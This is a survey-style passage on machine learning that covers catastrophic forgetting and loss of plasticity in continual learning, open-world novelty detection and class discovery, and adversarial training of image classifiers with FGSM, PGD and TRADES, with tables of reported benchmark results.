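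Selecting the right weights also requires knowing which task an input belongs to. The approach therefore suits task-incremental learning but leaves the main difficulty of class-incremental learning unsolved.

### How the methods compare

Van de Ven and colleagues tested methods from each family on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of photographs into ten groups of ten. They used similar networks and training for all methods. The table gives the final accuracy averaged over all tasks, with a dash where a method does not apply.

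| Method | MNIST: task | MNIST: domain | MNIST: class | CIFAR-100: task | CIFAR-100: domain | CIFAR-100: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| LwF | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| ER | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Separate networks | 99.6% | – | – | 76.8% | – | – |
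| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8% | – | – | 46.8% |
| Training on all data together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

In the class-incremental version of Split MNIST, a network with no protection scored about 20%, the score it would get by recognising the last two digits and forgetting the other eight. EWC did hardly any better, even though it did well when the model was given the task. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties such as EWC fail here because they give the network no way to compare classes from different tasks.

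Replay did much better in the harder settings, but it used a large buffer. ER kept 100 examples per class, which is less than 2% of the MNIST training images but 20% of those in CIFAR-100.

The generative classifier came closest to matching a model trained on all the CIFAR-100 data together. It learns a separate model of each class and chooses the class whose model fits an input best. Adding a class doesn't change the existing models, and the classifier doesn't need task labels. However, methods that used generative models had up to three times as many parameters as the others. For CIFAR-100, every method also started with fixed image-processing layers pretrained on CIFAR-10.

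A high task-incremental score does not necessarily mean that a method benefits from sharing weights between tasks. On CIFAR-100, small separate networks that together had as many parameters as the shared network did slightly better than EWC and ER. Those two methods reduced forgetting but gained nothing overall from sharing weights.

Buzzega and colleagues tested how much replay depends on buffer size. The table shows class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

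| Method and dataset | 200 examples | 500 examples | 5,120 examples | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 57.7% | 82.5% | 92.2% |
| DER++, CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 85.2% | 92.2% |
| ER, Tiny ImageNet | 8.5% | 10.0% | 27.4% | 60.0% |
| DER++, Tiny ImageNet | 11.0% | 19.4% | 39.0% | 60.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the stored logits helped most when the buffer was small. DER++'s advantage over ER fell from 20 percentage points to less than three when the buffer held 5,120 examples. On Tiny ImageNet, neither method worked well with a buffer of 200, which holds only about one image per class.

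These figures probably overstate what a deployed system could achieve. Buzzega and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy at the end of the whole sequence, but a deployed system's settings must be chosen before the later tasks arrive. They also trained on each CIFAR-10 task 50 times, while data from a live stream may be available only once.

One paper says that progressive networks are less accurate than replay, but its own task-incremental results on CIFAR-10 support this only for some replay methods with the largest buffer. Progressive networks scored 95.1%, while DER++ scored 93.9% with 500 stored examples and 96.1% with 5,120. Isolating each task's parameters, as progressive networks do, can therefore be a good choice when the task is known and old data must be deleted.

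### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn new tasks, even when no penalty restrains its weights. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard deep learning methods lose plasticity over long sequences of tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces the units that contribute least.

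A ReLU unit shows one way this can happen. If training makes the unit's input negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, and further training on similar data cannot revive it.

Networks can also come to represent all inputs using only a few independent features. Effective rank measures this from how strongly the features vary in each direction. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Ten equally strong directions give a value of 10, and one dominant direction gives a value close to 1.

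*Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network, for loss of plasticity. The network was trained on 200 successive tasks, each with five classes from CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy was 59.0%, reported as 14.9% below that of a network reset before each task. A reset network forgets everything, so the comparison measures only how well each network learns new tasks.

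The effective rank fell most in the deeper layers, where the weights also grew fastest. Continual backpropagation helped only slightly in all five configurations that Sun and colleagues tried. TRAC, a method that controls the size of training steps, helped much more, as did keeping the first 11 of the network's 12 blocks fixed.

Loss of plasticity is therefore a separate problem from forgetting, and a remedy for one type of network may not work for another. The experiments do not show that every network must eventually stop learning, or that occasional updates do much harm. A classifier that gained new classes four times a year would take 50 years to reach 200 tasks, but one that started a new task every day would take less than seven months.

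### Is perfect continual learning possible?

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what it would take to avoid forgetting altogether. They set a pass mark for each task, such as a maximum error. If SAT_t is the set of all weights that pass task t, an optimal learner must always have weights that pass every task so far:

w_t ∈ SAT₁ ∩ SAT₂ ∩ … ∩ SAT_t

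Finding such weights is at least as hard as deciding whether the sets overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this decision is NP-hard if the sets can have complicated enough shapes. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

Their other main result concerns how much a learner must remember. Suppose a model has one weight, any value between 0 and 1 passes the first task, and the learner settles on 0.2. The next task requires a value above 0.8. If the learner remembers only 0.2, it cannot tell that 0.9 passes both tasks while 1.5 fails the first. Because the next task could have required any part of the original range, the learner needed to remember the whole range.

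Knoblauch and colleagues prove more generally that, under what they call mild conditions, an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every meaningfully different solution that passes all earlier tasks. They call this perfect memory and use it to explain why replay usually beats penalties such as EWC. A replay buffer approximates the old tasks themselves, whereas EWC keeps one solution and a rough description of the solutions near it.

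The hardness result has less bearing on practice than the title suggests, because it concerns the worst case, with few limits on which tasks may follow one another. Finding the best weights for a neural network on a single fixed dataset is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training often works well.

The main example also seems to be easier than Knoblauch and colleagues claim. In it, a linear model must keep every prediction within ε of the right answer, which gives a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. A learner that kept all the inequalities could therefore solve this example quickly, and the main difficulty would be storing them.

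Neither theorem establishes how much a learner must forget if slightly worse results are acceptable. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with performance guarantees, and ask whether continual learning could have them too.

### Forgetting in large pre-trained models

Most of the experiments above used fairly small networks with little or no earlier training. Large pre-trained models can behave differently. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which control a robot using a camera image and a written instruction. They trained these models on one simulated task after another, with no special protection against forgetting, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a reward for success.

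Forgetting was measured as the average drop in a task's success rate after the model moved on to later tasks. Across the three main benchmarks, it was 0.3%, 1.0% and −2.4%, where a negative value means the model improved on earlier tasks. It stayed below 2% when the model, the simulator or the order of the tasks was changed. On the LIBERO-Spatial benchmark, simple sequential training reached 81.2% success, compared with 66.1% for EWC and 85.8% for training on all the tasks together.

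Hu and colleagues changed only a small part of each model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 32, B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Hu and colleagues removed each part of their method in turn to find out what prevented forgetting.

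| Training on LIBERO-Spatial | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning and LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3% |
| Supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7% |
| A small network instead of the large model | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| No LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9% |

All three parts mattered. The small network's forgetting score looks fairly low partly because it learned so little. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own actions. It makes the successful ones more likely, so the model changes gradually, whereas supervised examples can train the model toward actions it would almost never have chosen.

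These results don't show that large models have solved class-incremental learning, because the written instruction tells the robot which task to do, making the setting closer to task-incremental learning. The models also started with some skill, including a success rate of about 57% on LIBERO-Spatial, so training mostly improved existing abilities.

A low forgetting score can also hide a loss of robustness. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained the robot model Pi0 on four series of tasks, replaying stored demonstrations. Under the original conditions, forgetting was at most 2.6 percentage points and slightly negative in three of the series. They then tested the model on the same tasks with changes such as a different camera angle, new lighting or a reworded instruction.

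Under the changed conditions, average forgetting was 40, 48, 42 and 16 percentage points in the four series. Success often fell almost to zero after the model had learned one or two more tasks. The 16-point drop was smaller because it came from one of the hardest series, where the model's success rate under changed conditions was already low.

The information needed for the tasks may have survived. Ruiz and colleagues trained simple linear models to read an object's position from Pi0's internal signals. Linear models trained on normal scenes failed on altered ones, but those trained on altered scenes recovered much of the information. This suggests that the signals had changed form, so the rest of Pi0 could no longer use them properly.

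Ruiz and colleagues tested one model in a single run and did not use reinforcement learning, so their results do not contradict those of Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues varied the camera and lighting, but they gave each task its own conditions during training instead of changing the conditions after the model had learned the task. They also found that success on tasks outside the training sequence usually stayed the same or improved, which is some evidence that their models kept their general abilities. Whether those models would still perform old tasks under new conditions remains untested.

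### Language models in service

Large language models in public use generally do not learn continually. A developer trains a model on data up to a certain date, releases it with fixed weights, and later replaces it with an updated version. Between versions, newer information usually reaches the model through retrieval, in which software searches the web or a set of documents and adds relevant passages to the user's question. Developers do not disclose every change to their services, so outsiders cannot rule out smaller updates to the weights between announced releases.

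Retrieval cannot cause catastrophic forgetting because it doesn't change the model's weights. An operator can also easily correct outdated information by replacing a document, without retraining the model. But the software has to find the right passage every time, and retrieval works better for adding missing facts than for adding complex skills.

New releases can still involve forgetting. Developers often train a model in stages, first on large amounts of text and then on narrower sets of examples, and each later stage can damage what the model learned earlier, including its safety training. But developers can test a new release for these losses before users depend on it, unlike a system that updates itself while in use.

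## Joining novelty detection to continual learning

A system that detects new classes and learns them has to pass data from one step to the next, so each step's errors affect the steps after it.

### The open-world loop

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defined open-world recognition as a loop that a system repeats for as long as it is in use. The table lists the steps and the main errors each one passes on.

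| Step | What it passes on | Errors that come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | A score for each known class | Low scores for known classes that earlier updates have damaged |
| Reject | Inputs that fit no known class | False alarms; missed inputs keep a known label and leave the loop |
| Collect | A pool of rejected inputs | New classes mixed with unusual examples of old ones |
| Label | Named examples | Wrong names, or a second name for a known class |
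| Update | A classifier with more classes | All of the above, plus forgetting |

Novel inputs that the detector misses do harm out of proportion to their number. A zebra that the system accepts as a horse never reaches a labeller. The zebras that do reach one tend to be those least like horses, so the new class lacks the training examples that would best teach the classifier to tell the two animals apart.

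In Bendale and Boult's notation, K_t is the set of known classes at time t. If labelling the rejected inputs produces m new classes, K_{t+1} is K_t plus those m classes. The model must also limit open space risk for every class, old or new. Bendale and Boult say that every step would ideally be automatic, but they assume that people supply the labels.

Their own classifier, Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), represents each class c by the average μ_c of its training examples. Its score for an input x falls as x moves away from that average:

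f_c(x) ∝ 1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμ_c‖ / τ

The matrix W, learned from the first classes, determines which differences between images count most. A class's score is positive only for inputs within a distance τ of that class's average, and NNO rejects an input if no class has a positive score. To add a class, NNO averages the new examples and leaves the other averages alone, so it avoids the usual cause of catastrophic forgetting. But W stays fixed, so NNO has to separate new classes using distinctions it learned from the old ones.

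Bendale and Boult tested NNO on ImageNet. In the largest test, they learned W from 200 classes, added 300 more, and included 500 unknown classes among the test images. NNO did almost 74% better than an ordinary nearest-average classifier, but that classifier cannot reject anything, so it got every unknown image wrong. In a smaller test, adding a threshold on the ordinary classifier's softmax probabilities barely helped, which is better evidence for NNO's distance-based score.

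The classes added to the classifier came with ImageNet's labels, and the unknown classes stayed unknown throughout, so the experiment measured rejection and updating but not the effect of training on a pool of rejected images.

### Splitting a class into task and choice

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, argue that novelty detection is already part of class-incremental learning, even when no unknown classes appear. Suppose a model learns cats and dogs in one task and cows and horses in the next. To recognise a horse, it must favour the second task over the first and then choose horse over cow. In general, for class j of task k,

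P(class j | x) = P(class j | x, task k) × P(task k | x)

The first factor is the within-task probability and the second is the task probability. If a model shown a photograph of a horse assigns a probability of 0.70 to the correct task and 0.95 to "horse" within that task, the overall probability of "horse" is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the losses from the two factors add to give 0.051 + 0.357 = 0.408. Most of the loss comes from uncertainty about the task. Perfect within-task prediction would raise the overall probability of "horse" only to 0.70, while increasing the task probability to 0.90 would raise it to 0.855.

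The formula assumes that no input belongs to two classes or two tasks. A photograph of a cat beside a cow breaks this assumption, and so does a later task that adds "poodle" when the model already knows "dog". If an old class returns with more examples, Kim and colleagues treat them as extra data for the task that first contained that class.

Theorem 1 follows from the formula. If the within-task loss is at most ε and the task loss is at most δ, the total loss is at most ε + δ.

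Theorem 2 connects the task probability to novelty detection. Give each task k a detector, and let d_k be the probability it assigns to an input belonging to that task. Here the other learned tasks play the part of the unknown classes. A model with good task probabilities can use them as its detectors, and each detector's loss will be no higher than the task loss. In the other direction, good detectors give good task probabilities after rescaling:

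P(task k | x) = d_k / (d₁ + … + d_T)

This estimate gets worse as the number of tasks, T, grows, so detectors that are good enough for a short sequence can be too weak for a long one. Suppose the correct task's detector outputs 0.95 and every other detector outputs 0.05. With five tasks, the correct one receives 0.95/1.15, or 83% of the probability. With 20 tasks it receives 50%, and with 100 tasks only 16%.

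Theorem 3 combines these results into an upper limit on the total loss, given the within-task loss and the detectors' losses. Theorem 4 proves the converse, that any class-incremental model with a low loss contains a good within-task predictor, a good task predictor and a good detector for each task. The proof adds up the model's own probabilities. If the model gives "horse" 0.665, its total for cows and horses is at least 0.665, so its task loss can't exceed its class loss.

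These detectors only have to tell learned tasks apart. A model could separate cats, dogs, cows and horses perfectly and still call every zebra a horse. Kim and colleagues extend the theory to unseen classes by adding an "unknown" task, whose probability is high when every detector rejects the input:

P(unknown | x) = Π(1 − d_k) / [Σ d_k + Π(1 − d_k)]

If two detectors output 0.1 and 0.2, the product (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2) is 0.72 and the sum of the outputs is 0.3. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.72/(0.72 + 0.3), or about 71%. Versions of the four theorems also hold here, provided the detectors work on unseen classes too.

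These theorems show what the parts of a finished model must achieve, but not how to train them or prevent forgetting. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) goes further with a proof that class-incremental learning is learnable. The proof assumes, among other things, that OOD detection is learnable, which Fang and colleagues showed is not true in general.

### Methods built on the theory

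Kim and colleagues used parameter isolation to protect old tasks and added a strong detector to choose among the tasks. They tried two isolation methods. HAT (hard attention to the task) learns which units each task needs and blocks later changes to the connections between them. SupSup keeps the network's original weights and learns which of them to switch on for each task.

The detector, CSI, trains the network on rotated copies of each image, with each rotation labelled as a separate class. An upside-down horse, for example, is treated as not quite a horse, so the network learns to detect small departures from its known classes. The combined methods, HAT+CSI and Sup+CSI, store no examples from earlier tasks. They run an input through every task's part of the network and choose the class with the largest output.

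Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 5 tasks, CIFAR-100 into 10 or 20, and Tiny ImageNet into 5 or 10. The table compares the final accuracy of the new methods with the isolation methods alone and with two replay methods, DER++ and BiC. The replay methods stored 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the other datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | Average |
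|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 62.7% | 41.1% | 25.6% | 38.5% | 29.8% | 39.5% |
| SupSup | 62.4% | 44.6% | 34.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| DER++ | 66.0% | 53.7% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 30.5% | 46.5% |
| BiC | 61.4% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 41.7% | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| HAT+CSI | 87.8% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| Sup+CSI | 86.0% | 65.1% | 60.2% | 48.9% | 45.7% | 61.2% |

Better detection explains much of the improvement, but not all of it, because CSI also raised HAT's within-task accuracy from 84% to 92% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Dividing overall accuracy by within-task accuracy gives a rough estimate that HAT chose the right task 49% of the time and HAT+CSI 69%. By this estimate, better task choice accounts for about three-quarters of the gain.

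The gains also required heavy training, with 700 passes through each task's data and eight versions of every image. When Kim and colleagues trained DER++, BiC and a third replay method on the same altered images, all three got worse, probably because the extra training made them forget more. The advantage was smaller on easy data. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022), which contains the same four theorems, reports 94.4% for HAT+CSI on MNIST, slightly below the 95.3% for DER++, and 80.7% for Sup+CSI.

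In practice, accuracy follows detection less closely than the theorems might lead one to expect. Kim and colleagues applied ODIN, a detector that adjusts a trained network's outputs, to 13 methods. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy and detection AUC moved in the same direction for 12 of the 13. On CIFAR-10, however, ODIN lowered the AUC of a replay method called HAL from 86% to 76% but raised its accuracy from 33% to 45%.

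This is consistent with the theorems, which concern cross-entropy rather than AUC. AUC measures how well a single detector ranks inputs, but choosing a task requires comparing scores from different detectors. If one task's scores are all too high, its AUC is unaffected, but inputs from other tasks may be assigned to it. Using a few stored examples to rescale each task's outputs raised HAT+CSI's average accuracy from 59.7% to 62.1%.

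Stored examples can also train the detectors directly. In *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue that an ordinary OOD detector is not the best way to choose among learned tasks, because it doesn't use the information the system already has about the other tasks. MORE, Kim and colleagues' replay method, uses some of this information. It gives each task's classifier an extra "unknown" class, trained on stored images from other tasks. It also favours tasks whose class averages are close to the input in Mahalanobis distance.

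MORE adds small trainable modules to a fixed vision transformer. Kim and colleagues pretrained the transformer on 611 ImageNet classes, after removing 389 that resembled classes in the tests, and used it for the baselines too. MORE averaged 71.6% over the five tests, compared with 66.9% for DER++ and 68.3% for PASS, the best baseline. Halving the number of stored images left MORE at 71.4% but reduced DER++ to 62.2%. MORE may need fewer images because it uses them only to learn what lies outside each task.

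### Novelty detection as tasks accumulate

MORE was less impressive at detecting classes it had not yet learned. Its average AUC was 82.2%, compared with 80.5% for HAT and 78.1% for DER++. It beat HAT by nine points in accuracy but by less than two in novelty detection, so learning to tell known tasks apart did not improve the detection of unseen ones as much.

Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues examined how novelty detection changes as a model learns classes in sequence in *Continual Novelty Detection* (2021). They divided Tiny ImageNet into ten stages of 20 classes and, after each stage, sorted the test images into three groups: known images, which the model still classified correctly; images from classes it had not yet learned; and forgotten images, which it had once classified correctly but now got wrong.

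Detection generally worsened as the stages accumulated, even though the first group contained only correctly classified images. At the last evaluation, the AUC for classes from earlier stages was 64% with no protection against forgetting and 77% with LwF. But LwF reduced the AUC for the newest classes from 80% to 77%.

The simple softmax score worked best overall, and Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse, the reverse of their ranking on many fixed benchmarks. The Mahalanobis detector computed each class's average when the class was new, and these averages went out of date as later training changed the network's features. MORE largely avoids this problem by protecting the features of earlier tasks.

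Forgotten images were hard to tell from new ones. With a replay buffer of 25 images per class, the softmax score separated the two groups with an error of about 46% after both the second and the ninth stage, compared with 50% for guessing. In an open-world loop, many forgotten images could therefore go to labellers as examples of new classes. If the labellers recognise them, the loop can use them to restore the old class, but an automatic system may create a duplicate class.

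How much detectors confuse forgotten images with new ones depends on the data. In a sequence of eight very different datasets, such as flowers, cars and letters, detectors could separate the two much more easily. In a hospital or in wildlife camera footage, new classes are more likely to resemble the old ones.

### Naming a new class

Kim and colleagues leave labelling out of their theory and experiments, and assume each task arrives with labelled data. In their view, a system generally needs human help to learn the names of new classes and to check whether its detector was right.

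Some systems ask experts to label what the model doesn't recognize. In the object-detection setting of *Looking Beyond the Known* (2025), a human expert reviews the unknown objects and identifies the new classes before the model updates. Other systems can ask their users. Kim and colleagues cite a chatbot that asks people what an unfamiliar request meant, but it stores the answers and looks them up later instead of retraining a network. Asking users is cheaper than hiring experts, but it also lets an attacker supply false labels.

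The labellers must also decide how specific the new category should be. Kim and colleagues give the example of a dog, which could be labelled "dog" or by its breed. The right choice depends on the application, since an animal shelter may need the breed while a driverless car does not. If two labellers choose differently, the same animal ends up in two classes, which breaks the theory's assumption that classes don't overlap.

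Even careful labelling may yield few examples of each new class. In the earlier example of false alarms, only 80 of the 575 inputs the detector flagged were unknown. If those 80 came equally from ten new classes, the labellers would have to review all 575 to get eight examples of each.

*OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested learning from so few examples on OpenEarthSensing, a collection of remote-sensing images in 189 classes. The model first learned 109 classes from plentiful data, then the other 80 in groups of ten. The best of three methods finished with 66.6% accuracy when it had five examples of each new class and 59.6% when it had one. For the other two, the number of examples made almost no difference. These overall accuracies are a poor measure of how well the methods learned the new classes, because a model that recognised only the original 109 would score 58% if all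 classes were equally common.

### Discovering classes without labels

Novel class discovery tries to find the new classes in unlabelled data. A common approach is to cluster the rejected inputs by their features. The k-means algorithm, for example, starts with k centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

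Clustering produces numbered groups, which someone still has to name before people can use them. The groups may also follow the wrong distinction. Clustering might separate day and night photographs of zebras, or put zebras and antelopes together because both stand on grass. The result also depends on k, the number of clusters, and in an open world nobody knows how many new classes there are.

*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) describes a complete system that creates classes from unknown data and then learns them incrementally. The paper reports a highest average accuracy of 82.5% over four rounds and a minimum of 65.9%.

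Xiang and colleagues ran a harder test that doubled the number of classes in one step. Their model learned 94 OpenEarthSensing classes from labelled data and reached 91.3% accuracy. It then received unlabelled images from these classes and 95 new ones. A detector flagged images as new, clustering divided them into classes, and a continual learning method updated the model. The table shows the accuracy of each detector and the final accuracy over all 189 classes with three updating methods. One of these, iCaRL, replays stored examples.

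| Detector | Known inputs | Unknown inputs | Final accuracy, EWC | Final accuracy, LwF | Final accuracy, iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.2% | 55.0% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 50.3% |
| Maximum logit | 90.6% | 63.9% | 29.8% | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| ViM | 93.5% | 60.0% | 31.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

The best result, 51.3%, is close to the 49.7% a model would score by recognising all the original classes and none of the new ones, if the classes were equally common. Xiang and colleagues attribute the decline to noise in the discovered classes. They did not repeat this test with correct labels for the new images, so their results don't show how much of the decline is due to noise.

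A more accurate detector did not always produce a better model. ViM, which combines features with logits, beat the softmax score on both known and unknown inputs, yet iCaRL finished 16.5 points lower with ViM than with softmax. The kinds of mistakes a detector makes may therefore matter as well as their number. For example, a few false alarms might do little harm if they are scattered over many classes, but could form their own cluster if they all come from one class.

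An automated loop also leaves many decisions to its designers. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026) notes that most continual learning and open-world methods still fix the form of the input, the type of model and the learning procedure in advance.

A change in the input can disrupt the whole loop. In Xiang and colleagues' separate tests of detection, the softmax score had an AUROC of 88% for unknown classes similar to the known ones, but only 61% when the test involved a shift to infrared images. After such a sensor change, a system could collect and cluster familiar scenes, then add them to its list as new classes.

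## Training against adversarial inputs

An attacker can cause more errors than a new sensor does, with a much smaller change to the input, by picking the change that most harms a particular classifier.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how this works. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. Suppose an attacker may change every input value by at most ε, which researchers call an ℓ∞ budget. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, for a total shift of

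ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|)

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, the attack shifts the score by 0.96. This changes the answer for every image with a score between 0 and 0.96.

Random noise of the same size moves the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each value rises or falls by 8/255, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.017. The attacker's advantage over noise is the square root of the number of input values, about 55 here, so it grows with the size of the image. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on altered ones that look perfect.

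Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this explanation and extended it to deep networks, which consist largely of linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks a network as if it were linear near the input x:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL)

The attack computes the gradient ∇ₓL with respect to the input values instead of the weights, and uses only its signs. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

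Training that network on digits with random noise barely helped. It still misclassified 86% or 90% of the attacked digits, depending on the type of noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger version on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM-altered digits, it misclassified 17.9% of the attacked digits.

The linear explanation is incomplete for deep networks. A ReLU network is linear only within each region of its input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that FGSM usually moves an input into a different region. The network was also less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that these results falsify the explanation's basic assumption. But neighbouring regions can have similar weights, so a linear estimate may still give a useful attack direction, and FGSM's success suggests that it often does.

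### Adversarial training step by step

Classical training minimises the average loss on the inputs as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replace each input's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over w: E[ max L(y, f(x + δ, w)) ], where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the allowed change to the input that maximizes the loss inside the brackets, and the developer trains the model to minimize that worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no allowed change can make the model misclassify it.

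Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps where FGSM takes one large one:

1. Start from a random point at which every value is within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values.
3. Move every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
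4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel's original value is 100 and the attack starts it at 103, steps that keep raising it would take it to 105, 107 and then 108, the limit, where it would stay.

Adversarial training adds this attack to the ordinary training loop. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and updates the weights. The next batch needs a new attack because the update has changed which alterations increase the loss most. With seven attack steps, each batch takes eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

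PGD might miss the worst alteration. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. It found many different maxima, but their losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that a network that resisted PGD would also resist other gradient-based attacks.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When the allowed perturbation was large, networks trained only on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unperturbed images.

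On CIFAR-10, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, and the resulting network classified only 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

### TRADES

A developer may want to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, makes this possible by splitting the robust error into two parts:

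robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model misclassifies. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that are close enough to a decision boundary (within ε) for an attacker to push them across. In one CIFAR-10 test, a TRADES network misclassified 15.1% of the unaltered images, and the PGD attack changed the answer on another 28.3%, for a total robust error of 43.4%.

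TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

minimise E[ L(y, f(x)) + (1/λ) max L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term compares the model's output with the correct label. The second compares the model's outputs on the original input x and the altered input x′, which is chosen to make the two outputs differ as much as possible. Raising 1/λ gives more weight to the second term. The table shows the effect on a smaller CIFAR-10 network attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

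| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increased robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and increased robust accuracy by only 5.9. On the easier MNIST digits, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

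*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the second term pulls the two outputs together even when the first one is wrong. If a network mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, TRADES also trains it to classify the altered copies as dogs. A later method, MART, treats correctly classified and misclassified examples separately for this reason.

The second term does not use the correct label, so developers can compute it on unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect.

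### Why robustness needs more data

Extra images matter because robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple problem with two classes. Each input has d values, and each class is a round cloud of points, one centred on θ and the other on −θ, where θ is a list of d numbers whose typical size is 1. The noise in each value may be as large as a constant times d^¼.

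A single labelled example can be enough to learn a linear classifier with an error of at most 1%, with high probability. But if an attacker can change every input value by up to ε, the number of examples required grows at least roughly as ε²√d for any learning algorithm, where d is the number of input values.

In the linear example, resisting an attacker takes more training data than classifying ordinary inputs because of noise in the weights. A classifier learned from one training example uses that example as its weights, including its noise. On an ordinary input, the noise in different weights largely cancels. The shift an attacker can cause depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which cannot cancel. Averaging n training examples divides the noise by √n, so it takes many to make the attacker's shift small.

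For a fixed ε, the requirement grows about as fast as √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. These values show how the requirement scales but don't predict its size, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and real images do not form round clusters.

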